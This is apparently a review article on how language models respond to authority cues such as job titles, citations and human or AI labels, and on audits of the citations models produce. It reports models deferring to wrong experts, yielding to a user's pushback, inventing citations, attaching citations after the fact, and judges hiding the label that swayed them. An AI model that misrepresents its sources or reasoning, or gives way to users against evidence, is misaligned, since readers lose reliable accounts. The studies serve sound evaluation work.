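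Mammen and colleagues looked for the effect inside the models by building a steering vector, a list of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity while it processes text. They prepared correct answers to about 30 questions in each subject, written in expert and beginner styles with no titles attached. The vector was the average difference in internal activity between the most and least expert styles. On MedMCQA, subtracting it while a physician endorsed a wrong answer brought accuracy back towards normal. Adding it made low-ranking sources more persuasive. The vector came only from writing style but changed how models responded to job titles, which suggests that models represent both signs of expertise similarly. The paper reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size, so some of the recovery may have come from disturbing the model in general.

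### When following the expert is a mistake

Mammen and colleagues treat deference as a vulnerability, but a weak model may do well to follow an expert. Suppose that the physician is right with probability p, and that the physician's mistakes fall at random across the questions. From the figures in the table, the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy with the physician's endorsement would be:

Accuracy = 0.924p + 0.187(1 − p)

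When p is above 0.48, this is higher than the 54.3% the model scores alone. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model would score 85%. The same calculation for Phi-4-Reasoning, which scores 69.5% on its own, gives a threshold of 0.57. Deference would raise both models' scores as long as the physician was right somewhat more often than not. A real physician's mistakes would probably fall on harder questions, many of which the model would also get wrong, so following those mistakes would lower the model's score less than the formula implies.

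Some of the models had almost no basis for rejecting an endorsed answer. Phi-4 answered 18.1% of the algebra problems correctly, about what it would get by guessing among five options, and a model that is guessing should follow anyone who does better than chance. The models' deference tracked the endorser's rank, which shows that they distinguish between titles, as the researchers argue, but not that they give titles too much weight.

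Deferring to authority is a mistake when a model already has better evidence than the cue provides. Researchers can approximate this case by testing only questions that the model answers correctly without help. This is like measuring a person's resistance to incorrect advice, and researchers also need to measure how readily the model adopts correct advice.

### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how models respond to identical answers attributed to different sources. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". Other versions attributed the answers to friends or other language models, and the group had one, three, five or nine members. They made the group's answer correct for a random half of the questions. They used 300 questions from each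 of three datasets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement.

When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed them 36.5% of the time. They followed nine other language models 16.0% of the time, and friends about as often. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong when the prompt had no added line giving others' answers, so wrong answers from other models raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points and those from experts by about 25. On the reasoning questions, the models followed wrong experts 39.0% of the time and wrong language models 15.5%. On the moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%, though a "wrong" answer there means only one that differs from the dataset's label.

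In a second experiment, a person and another language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answer, and did so on about 7% of reading questions when the person was an expert. When they did change, they switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time. If the person was a friend, they switched to the friend's answer only 40% of the time and to the other model's answer the rest of the time.

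Because the group was right only half the time, its answer was useless as evidence, and Bajaj and Tiganj conclude that the shifts reflect the label alone. But each prompt was separate, so a model could not learn how often these experts were wrong. If nine experts answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 4⁹, or about 262,000. A reader who believed the prompt would almost always follow them. A reader might also doubt the prompt, since nine experts are unlikely to misread a short passage in the same way. The experiment shows that models give experts more weight than friends or other models, which is sensible, but not whether they defer too much.

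The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, all from earlier generations. They had to answer in one word.

### Citations on true and false claims

Unlike an endorsement, a citation names a document that the reader could check. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) introduced FalseCite, a dataset that pairs false claims with misleading or invented citations. GPT-4o-mini, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, all small or older models, produced more false information when a false claim had a citation. This could be deference, but because the test uses only false claims, it cannot distinguish trust in citations from a general increase in mistakes when a citation is present.

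*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests true claims as well as false ones. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine. In a 2×2 design, true and false claims each appear with real citations and with fabricated ones. Each claim also appears without a citation for comparison. An LLM judge, Qwen3-8B, decided whether each of the tested model's answers contained a hallucination, meaning false information presented as fact.

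All seven models made more errors on true claims when the researchers added a fabricated citation. The table gives the error rate in that condition, the change from the same claims without a citation, and the direction of the change on false claims.

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Change from no citation (points) | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
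| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. A citation counted as real as long as the publication existed. Half of the citations came from a different subject from the claim, and the real citations for general knowledge all came from the science, law and medicine collections, so many of the real citations were unbacked cues.

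Khurana and colleagues say that every model made the most errors on true claims with fabricated citations. Their figures contradict this for Gemma 3 4B, which made errors on 42% of false claims without a citation. The increase in errors on true claims is still striking, because the researchers had added nothing that contradicted the claims.

A model that deferred to citations would accept cited claims more readily, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. None of the seven models did this, although the paper attributes their errors to the pressure of authority. Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as they would if citations made them less likely to accept a claim. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both, which looks more like confusion.

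Khurana and colleagues suggest that citations led Llama, GPT and Claude to examine false claims more closely. But a model isn't told in advance which claims are false, so if a citation makes it more sceptical of false claims, it will be more sceptical of true ones as well. This general scepticism could explain both results.

Other details partly support suspicion as the explanation. Error rates were highest in general knowledge, where Llama and Claude each misjudged about 77% of true claims with fabricated citations. An academic reference for an everyday fact may look out of place. On legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 had an error rate of 7% with citations from law and 36% with citations from other subjects, so mismatched citations seem to have increased its errors. But Claude showed almost no difference between matching and mismatched citations, so mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

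The scoring adds to the uncertainty because the judge gave each answer a single yes-or-no label. It might have counted an answer as a hallucination because the model denied a true claim, which would suggest suspicion; repeated an invented source as if it were real, which would suggest trust; or said that it could not confirm the claim, which would suggest caution. Two human annotators checked 1,500 of the outputs, but the published error rates don't separate these kinds of answer. Sorting the answers into those that accept the claim, reject it or question the source would largely resolve the uncertainty.

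The prestige of the cited source made no consistent difference to error rates. The researchers divided 480 journals and other venues into four tiers, and each model's error rate varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, in no regular order. An invented citation to *Nature* had about the same effect as one to an obscure journal, which suggests that the models had not copied people's respect for famous journals. The wording of the citation mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to [source]" was among the riskiest formats in most models, and giving only a name and a year was usually the safest.

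Fabricated citations had the smallest effects on legal claims, and many of these effects were not statistically significant. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive language of law leads models to apply stricter standards, and that low error rates left little room for an increase. The second explanation is hard to follow, since a low error rate leaves more room for an increase. The result also provides little evidence about legitimacy cues, because the fabricated legal citations named an author, a law journal and a year, as an academic citation would. They did not imitate a statute or an official notice, as the reference to section 48 did in the tenant's case.

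### Institutions and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, building or event, which disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to fictional government agencies, newspapers, social media users or named individuals, and asked the model which detail was correct. They measured the preference for a source as the change in an answer's probability when the labels appeared:

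Source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives a date of birth a 50% chance of being correct when no sources are labelled. If that rises to 65% when a government agency supports the date and a social media user supports the alternative, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models from four families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Government ranked first overall and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

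It is reasonable to trust a civil registry over an anonymous account on a date of birth, since the registry records such dates. Academic titles had only a weak effect in this experiment, but medical rank had large effects on MedQA. This may be because a doctorate gives nobody special knowledge of a stranger's date of birth, whereas a physician can be expected to know medicine. If so, the models respond more to relevant expertise than to status. The experiments differ in many other ways, so a direct test would have to compare the effect of the same title on questions where it is relevant and questions where it is not.

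Repetition produced a clearer mistake. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all the models switched to the user's version. The repetition shifted their preference by an average of 30 points, although a second copy from the same person adds no evidence. Identical tables from two different users shifted it by 34 points, but a single table with both users' names above it shifted it by only 6. Repeating the text therefore had far more effect than increasing the number of people behind it. If the property company's claim about repainting appeared on several websites, a chatbot that retrieved them all might prefer it to a correct government page.

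The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it showed when choosing between facts. Asking a model which source is more credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which one it will favour in practice.

### Legal arguments

Courts and public agencies are considering language models as aids to legal decisions, where almost every document contains authority cues. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how easily an advocate can sway a model in that role. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that both sides had a serious case. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 configurations of the same or other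 models acted as judges.

The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If only the merits of the case mattered, each advocate would win about half the time against any other. They defined a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as:

Persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of cases each advocate won, and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is 0.25, and if it wins them all, the score is 0.5. In each judge's most unequal pair of advocates, the stronger one won between 63% and about 90% of the time.

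A good judge should respond to a better argument, so a low persuadability score is not necessarily better than a high one. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, was one of the least persuadable judges, but it changed its decision in 58% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides. It seems to have been unable to tell the arguments apart. Even the most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its decision in 11% of cases when the order was reversed.

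The model judges' ratings did not fully match expert opinion. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1's arguments most highly, as the models did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard for assessing the models.

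Suttle and Lillis varied the advocate, not the authority cues, so their study provides only limited evidence about the effect of citing a precedent. Arguments that opened with a precedent won more often than those that opened with the text of the law, but arguments that relied mainly on precedent won less often than those that relied mainly on the text. An advocate can only use a strong precedent if one exists, so these patterns may reflect the strength of the underlying case. A direct test would give the judge the same argument with a real precedent, an invented one and none.

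The researchers also had each judge decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw the facts and the argument in a fresh prompt, and 55% of the time when the same argument came as a user's reply to its decision. This difference suggests that the model was giving way to the user.

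### Separating sources from users in newer models

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared models' deference to a source with their agreement with a user. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a wrong answer in one of two ways. One version read "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure" of the same answer. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

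In seven of the eight models, the verified source changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had originally got right. The seven included GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, which are larger and newer than most of the models in the experiments above. In the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither cue increased the number of wrong answers.

The source had more effect than the user in most of the models. Some of this gap may be due to wording, since the source's "verified" expresses more certainty than the user's "pretty sure". In the five open-weight models, which the researchers could study more closely, a hedged suggestion from a source changed the fewest answers and a verified source changed the most. A neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers in the models where the researchers tried it, so the mere presence of added text was not the main cause.

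Kumar and Chopra also identified one pattern of internal activity that appeared when a source endorsed an answer and another that appeared when a user did, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. Two other models gave similar results. In these models, at least, deference to sources is partly separate from agreement with users, so training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may leave it just as willing to follow a bad source.

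The 45% to 88% figure counts only questions that the model could already answer, so these changes are better evidence of a mistake than a fall in accuracy would be among models that were mostly guessing. But the prompt stated that someone had verified the source, and a person who was fairly sure of a trivia answer might also abandon it after learning that a verified source disagreed.

Academic prestige can also influence models when they choose between papers. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models 250 research queries, each with ten computer science papers, and asked for the best one. They kept the titles and abstracts unchanged but swapped details such as authors, affiliations, venue and citation counts between high-ranking and low-ranking papers. Five of the models were small and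 open-weight, and the other three were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Overall, the models changed their recommendation in 39% of cases, though some were much more susceptible than others. The new choice was significantly more likely than chance to be the paper with the more impressive details. The models ran on their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so a few of the changes might have happened without the swaps.

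In a pilot where three small models each chose among ten papers, the venue had the most influence on the choice and the authors' affiliation had almost none. AuthorityBench found no effect of venue prestige, but its models saw one claim with one citation, so they had no other venue to compare. Prestige is also more relevant to a recommendation, because selective venues reject more weak papers. The pilot's researchers count any change in the choice as bias, because the user had asked only for the paper that best addressed the query. A librarian who had only the abstracts might still use the venue to decide between two similar papers.

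A better test would give the model enough information to work out how much to rely on someone. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) did this with 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner. The rules specify how likely the partner is to succeed, what the model can learn from each result, and how much the model loses by checking the work or letting a mistake through, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision 99.0% of the time, and the other six models did so 80.9% to 93.2% of the time.

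In one group of scenarios, the models erred more often by checking too much than by trusting too much. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of the 32 cases where it was not worth the cost, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped worthwhile checks most often, in 8 of 42 cases. The models can evidently be cautious about a partner when the prompt gives figures for the risks. A job title or citation comes without such figures, so the model has to estimate how often physicians, registries or journals are right.

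## People and models tested on the same cues

Most of the experiments described so far tested only models. Mammen and colleagues, for example, ranked endorsers from student to physician but did not put the same questions to people. People might have followed the physician more than the models did, less, or only on questions they found hard. Without a human comparison, we can't say that the models inherited a human habit.

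To count as inherited, a model's bias should run in the same direction as the human one and appear under the same conditions. The Missouri students who expected to sit the exam largely ignored the source and went by the arguments, so a model that gave the source equal weight in all circumstances would not have copied their habit. Ideally, there would also be evidence that the model learned the bias from human writing or human votes. Tests in which people and models judge the same text with the same cue can address direction and conditions, but not where the bias came from.

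Several of these tests label a text as written by a person or by an AI. This label is a weaker authority cue than a professor's title, but both describe only the source of the text, not its content.

### Health advice from people and machines

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions with answers by professionals and had GPT-4o answer the same questions. They labelled some answers with their true source and others with the wrong one. Forty people each read 12 answers and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 5. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task.

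People rated answers with the human label 3.80 on average and answers with the AI label 3.67. All eight models also rated answers higher under the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

People rated their trust in GPT-4o's answers 0.23 points higher than in the professionals' answers, whatever the label. The label itself had a smaller effect, of 0.13 points. The models also preferred GPT-4o's answers.

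Sun and colleagues also gave the models a meaningless label, "[TAG]". Ratings with this label were closer to those with the human label than to those with the AI label, so the AI label seems to have lowered the models' ratings, rather than the human label raising them. The experiment with people had no such condition, so it cannot show whether the same was true of them.

### What attention can and cannot show

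Eye-tracking showed that the participants looked at the label more often when it named a human source, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. This fits Chaiken and Ledgerwood's view that doubt leads people to examine the content.

Sun and colleagues looked for a parallel in six open-weight models. When a language model produces a word, it assigns a weight to each earlier token (a word or part of a word), which determines how much information it draws from that position. These are its attention weights. The researchers added up the weights in the model's last layer for the label and for the answer, divided each sum by the number of tokens, and compared the two:

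LogRatio = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

The ratio was positive under every label and higher for the human label than for the AI label. It compares attention per token, so it can be positive even when the answer gets more attention overall. For example, if a 10-token label gets 5% of the attention and a 200-token answer gets 40%, the answer gets eight times as much in total, but each label token gets 2.5 times as much as each answer token.

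Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but not what the information is or whether it changes the rating. The clearest sign of this is that the meaningless label often drew the most attention but did not produce the most trust. The label also came before the answer in the prompt, so the model's internal representation of the answer could already reflect the label.

The models' uncertainty is more informative because it concerns the ratings themselves. The models spread their probability more evenly over the five possible ratings under the AI label than under the human label or the meaningless one. Their certainty was about the same under those two. The meaning of the AI label therefore affected the output, though this does not explain why. To show that attention to the label causes the effect, researchers would have to block that attention and check whether the ratings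 change, much as Kumar and Chopra removed patterns of internal activity.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that LLM judges favoured text with an expert label over text with a human label, and both over text with an AI label. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label, so asking a model for its reasons does not reliably show whether a label affected its judgement.

### Literary style

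The label had much larger effects in an experiment on literary style. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) chose 30 styles from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells an incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 models which version matched the style better. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels reversed.

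| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The effect was larger in all 13 models than in people. The original labels named Queneau, whose reputation might have added to the effect, but the models were about as biased when the labels read only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The researchers did not repeat this check with people, so part of the human effect may be due to Queneau's name.

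One exercise, a lipogram, bans the letter "e". Queneau's English translator obeyed the rule, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. When the labels were correct, 39% of people and 29% of model runs chose GPT-4's version. When the labels were reversed, 18% of people and 64% of model runs chose it. Each percentage comes from fewer than 40 responses, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the same label seems to have made people stricter about a broken rule and models more lenient. Models are often poor at tasks that involve individual letters, so they may have relied on the label because they could not check the rule.

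The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 called the translator's Cockney version "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labelled as AI, although models had praised its phonetic spelling when it was labelled correctly. A second experiment, with 14 models, produced 5,846 pairs of explanations, with only the labels changed between the two. The models switched their choice in 32.5% of the pairs, and when they did, they nearly always reversed at least one of their arguments.

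### Faulty arguments

The pattern reversed when people and models judged logic. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 32 comments on news articles to 505 US adults. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition or a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw one of four labels throughout, or none. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance. Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5 and, at the end, how much they trusted the commenter.

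| Label | People's rating of fallacious comments | People's trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

A human label raised the rating of a fallacious comment by almost a full point, but made little difference to sound comments, which averaged 3.84. People rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones when there was no label, but only about half a point above them with the human label. Participants in the two groups whose labels put the human first finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they examined the comments less closely.

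GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same comments under the same labels. No two labels produced significantly different ratings. The researchers measured how far the label changed the penalty for a fallacy with a statistic called partial eta squared:

η_p² = variation due to the effect / (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

It was 0.44 for people and below 0.01 for the models. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because unexplained variation has different causes in people and in models, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

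People who saw no label distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones at least as well as any of the models did. Gemini rated sound comments 1.2 points higher than fallacious ones, and GPT and Claude rated them 0.7 points higher. The human label seems to have stopped people from using this ability. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, while the models were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition.

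Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to labels depends on the task and the model. The task probably matters more here, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also tested in *Label Effects*, where the label did affect ratings. Who wrote a piece of health advice is some evidence of whether to trust it, but who wrote an argument has no bearing on whether it is valid. People used labels in both cases, so a model that uses them only where they are informative has not simply copied the human bias.

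### Scientific claims

Researchers often report findings as generics, which are statements about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "many", for example "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". A generic makes a single result sound like established knowledge, although it is not strictly an authority cue because it cites nobody. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpret such claims. They wrote three versions of each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine: a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might". They collected 50 sets of responses from each model.

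The table shows how other raters' scores for the generic versions differed from laypeople's, on five-point scales. "Impact" is how likely the rater was to read more about the finding, share it or use it.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (n.s.) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
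| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Both models gave higher ratings than laypeople on every measure, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest. The relevant experts were more cautious. A reader who asks a chatbot to judge a scientific claim may therefore get something closer to an exaggerated lay opinion than to a scientist's judgement.

It is less clear that the wording caused the high ratings. The models also rated the past-tense and hedged versions as more credible than laypeople did, and changes in wording affected the models' credibility ratings about as much as they affected laypeople's. The models may trust scientific findings in general, or they may give high ratings to most things. The study included no claims from outside science, so it could not distinguish between these explanations. The models may also have known that some findings were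 well supported; DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research.

Wording did affect the groups differently when they judged how widely a claim applies. Psychologists narrowed their interpretation of past-tense claims by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, while the two models differed from laypeople in the opposite direction, by 0.20 and 0.28 points.

The models also differed from each other. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 4% for DeepSeek and 6% for the people who gave a preference. Most people preferred "this study suggests".

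### Competence, kindness and honesty

Authority cues usually work by implying that someone is competent. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, described competence directly. They wrote profiles of people who were high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and varied each trait independently, along with age, gender and religion. Five models (43,200 runs in total) and about 1,000 people then decided, for example, how much to lend the person or how long to leave a child with them.

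Competence and integrity generally increased trust among both people and models, but the models reacted more strongly to the descriptions. In a scenario about a senior manager, the difference between the high- and low-competence profiles was 3.58 rating points for the models and 1.57 for people. In the donation scenario, none of the three traits significantly predicted how much people gave, though they did predict the amounts most of the models suggested.

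People also let one trait affect their view of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. This is one way a title or credential can make a person seem right about everything. The effect was weaker in the models. In the manager scenario, the correlation between ratings of competence and integrity was 0.54 for people and between 0.00 and 0.35 for the five models, although the profiles varied the two traits independently.

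Overall, the models were at least as biased as people. In the loan scenario, most models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman with the same profile, while people's demographic biases were weaker and less consistent. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), both people and models rated a news article lower if it disclosed the use of AI, but only the models' ratings also depended on the author's race and gender.

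The models may seem extreme partly because of how they are compared with people. A thousand people bring different experiences and use rating scales differently, whereas repeated runs of one model come from the same system, so the models look more consistent. Differences in how people use the scales could also exaggerate the human halo effect, because people who give high ratings to everything create correlations between traits.

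### Why a match does not reveal the origin

People and models matched most closely in the direction that cues moved their judgements of trust and quality. Models usually responded to the same cues as people, often more strongly. The conditions under which cues had an effect matched poorly. Labelling a bad argument as human-written shielded it from criticism by people but not by models, and competence created a stronger halo effect in people than in models.

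Even if models responded to cues exactly as people do, the origin of the habit would be uncertain. People and models could have formed it separately by learning which sources tend to be reliable, which is one of the rival explanations for following cues. A model might also have learned the habit from text describing it. Lerman and Dover added four less familiar scenarios because they worried that the models were repeating published research on trust in managers. The models separated the three traits much as the textbook theory does, and more neatly than people did. The habit could also come from developers' choices. For example, a chatbot trained to warn users that AI makes mistakes may learn to discount text with an AI label without learning from any reader's preference.

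Haverals and Martin argue that preference training teaches models to treat human judgement as the standard, and so to favour whatever has a human label. Sun and colleagues raise a similar possibility more cautiously. Neither experiment isolated the effect of preference training.

A difference in strength does not rule out inheritance either. If 60% of readers prefer the passage with the human label, a model that learned from them and always gives the most popular answer will choose that passage every time. Such exaggeration cannot reverse a preference, so it does not explain the lipogram result, where the label moved people and models in opposite directions.

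Testing the same model before and after preference training would help show where the effect comes from. The model may not follow instructions well before this training, but researchers can still read the probability it gives to each rating. An effect that appears only after training could come from the judges' votes or from the developers' instructions. Retraining the model on votes from judges who never saw a label, while keeping the instructions unchanged, would help separate these two causes.

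## Audits of the cues that models put in their answers

The experiments described so far gave a model a cue and recorded how it responded, whereas audits examine the cues in the model's own answers. An auditor collects answers to realistic questions, then checks the citations and wording against the sources. This is the most direct way to find out whether models introduce unsupported cues. But because an audit involves no readers, it can show how common these cues are, not whether they influence readers' judgement.

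### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the tenant's chatbot had given her three claims, each with a citation. It said that landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear, citing a government guide; that a court had treated faded paint as ordinary wear, citing a case by name; and that she had 30 days to dispute a deduction, citing a charity's page about deposits.

An auditor splits the answer into these claims, because the citations may not all be good, and looks for each source. The guide and the charity's page both open, but no law report contains the case, so the model has invented it. The auditor then reads the two sources that exist. The guide supports the claim about ordinary wear. The charity's page is on the right subject but gives a deadline of 14 days, so it does not support the claim of 30 days. Two of the three citations are therefore unbacked cues, and an auditor who checked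 only whether the sources existed would have caught only the invented case.

Some auditors use finer categories. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) has separate codes for a journal article that does not exist, a real trial cited as finding a large benefit when it found none, and a vitamin C paper cited for a claim about bipolar disorder. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) adds the question of whether a source is adequate for what the reader plans to do. A study of healthy young men might support a sentence about a drug's safety but still be a poor guide for a pregnant woman. Most audits don't go this far, so a citation that passes may still deserve little weight.

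Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, summarise the checks in two ratios:

Citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

Citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the claim / all pairs of a claim and a listed source that supports it

In the worked example, an answer has seven citations and four are accurate, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten cases where a listed source supports a claim in the answer, and the answer cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 4/10. A model could raise its accuracy by adding citations only to its safest claims, but this would lower its thoroughness.

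*DeepTRACE* required about 80,000 checks of whether a source supported a statement. Audits of this size rely on LLM judges, whose mistakes affect the results. If 20% of citations lack support, and a judge misclassifies 12% of the supported citations and 12% of the unsupported ones, the measured rate of unsupported citations would be 0.88 × 20% + 0.12 × 80% = 27%. If most citations lacked support, the same judge's errors would make the measured rate too low. The published rates are therefore more reliable as rough estimates than as exact values.

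### Citations attached after the answer

A citation can support a claim and still misrepresent where the claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model also used that source to produce the claim. A model asked for the capital of Germany may know the answer from training, write "Berlin", and then look for a document to cite, which they call post-rationalisation. If it picks a document stating that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful, and if it picks one about Berlin's nightlife, the citation is neither.

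If a model answers first and then looks for a matching source, it will do the same when its answer is false, so its citations are weaker evidence than they appear to be. A reader who only wants to know the capital of Germany may not care whether the model worked this way.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different source. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

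The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three research agents that other groups had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly, so this kind of training evidently does not teach a model to cite the source it used.

Wallat and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, up to 57%, with a larger model. Their test counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, because the model had written them originally. Khan and Bhuyan also ran each question without the planted words for comparison, so their lower figures are more reliable.

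Both tests measure how often a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, not what share of ordinary citations models attach afterwards. In the Batman example, the words also made the episode summary somewhat relevant to the question, since it already mentioned the Joker.

### Search assistants and research agents

Invented sources are the easiest fault to count. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses in models' answers opened. They looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. Across ten systems, 5% to 18% of addresses did not open and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, but they count a real page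 as invented if the archive never saved it, so the true rate could be lower.

Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Most of this difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a smaller share than any of the four OpenAI search models in the comparison.

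Most links do open, so what the pages contain matters more. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited reports by 14 models, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for six of the commercial models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
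|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

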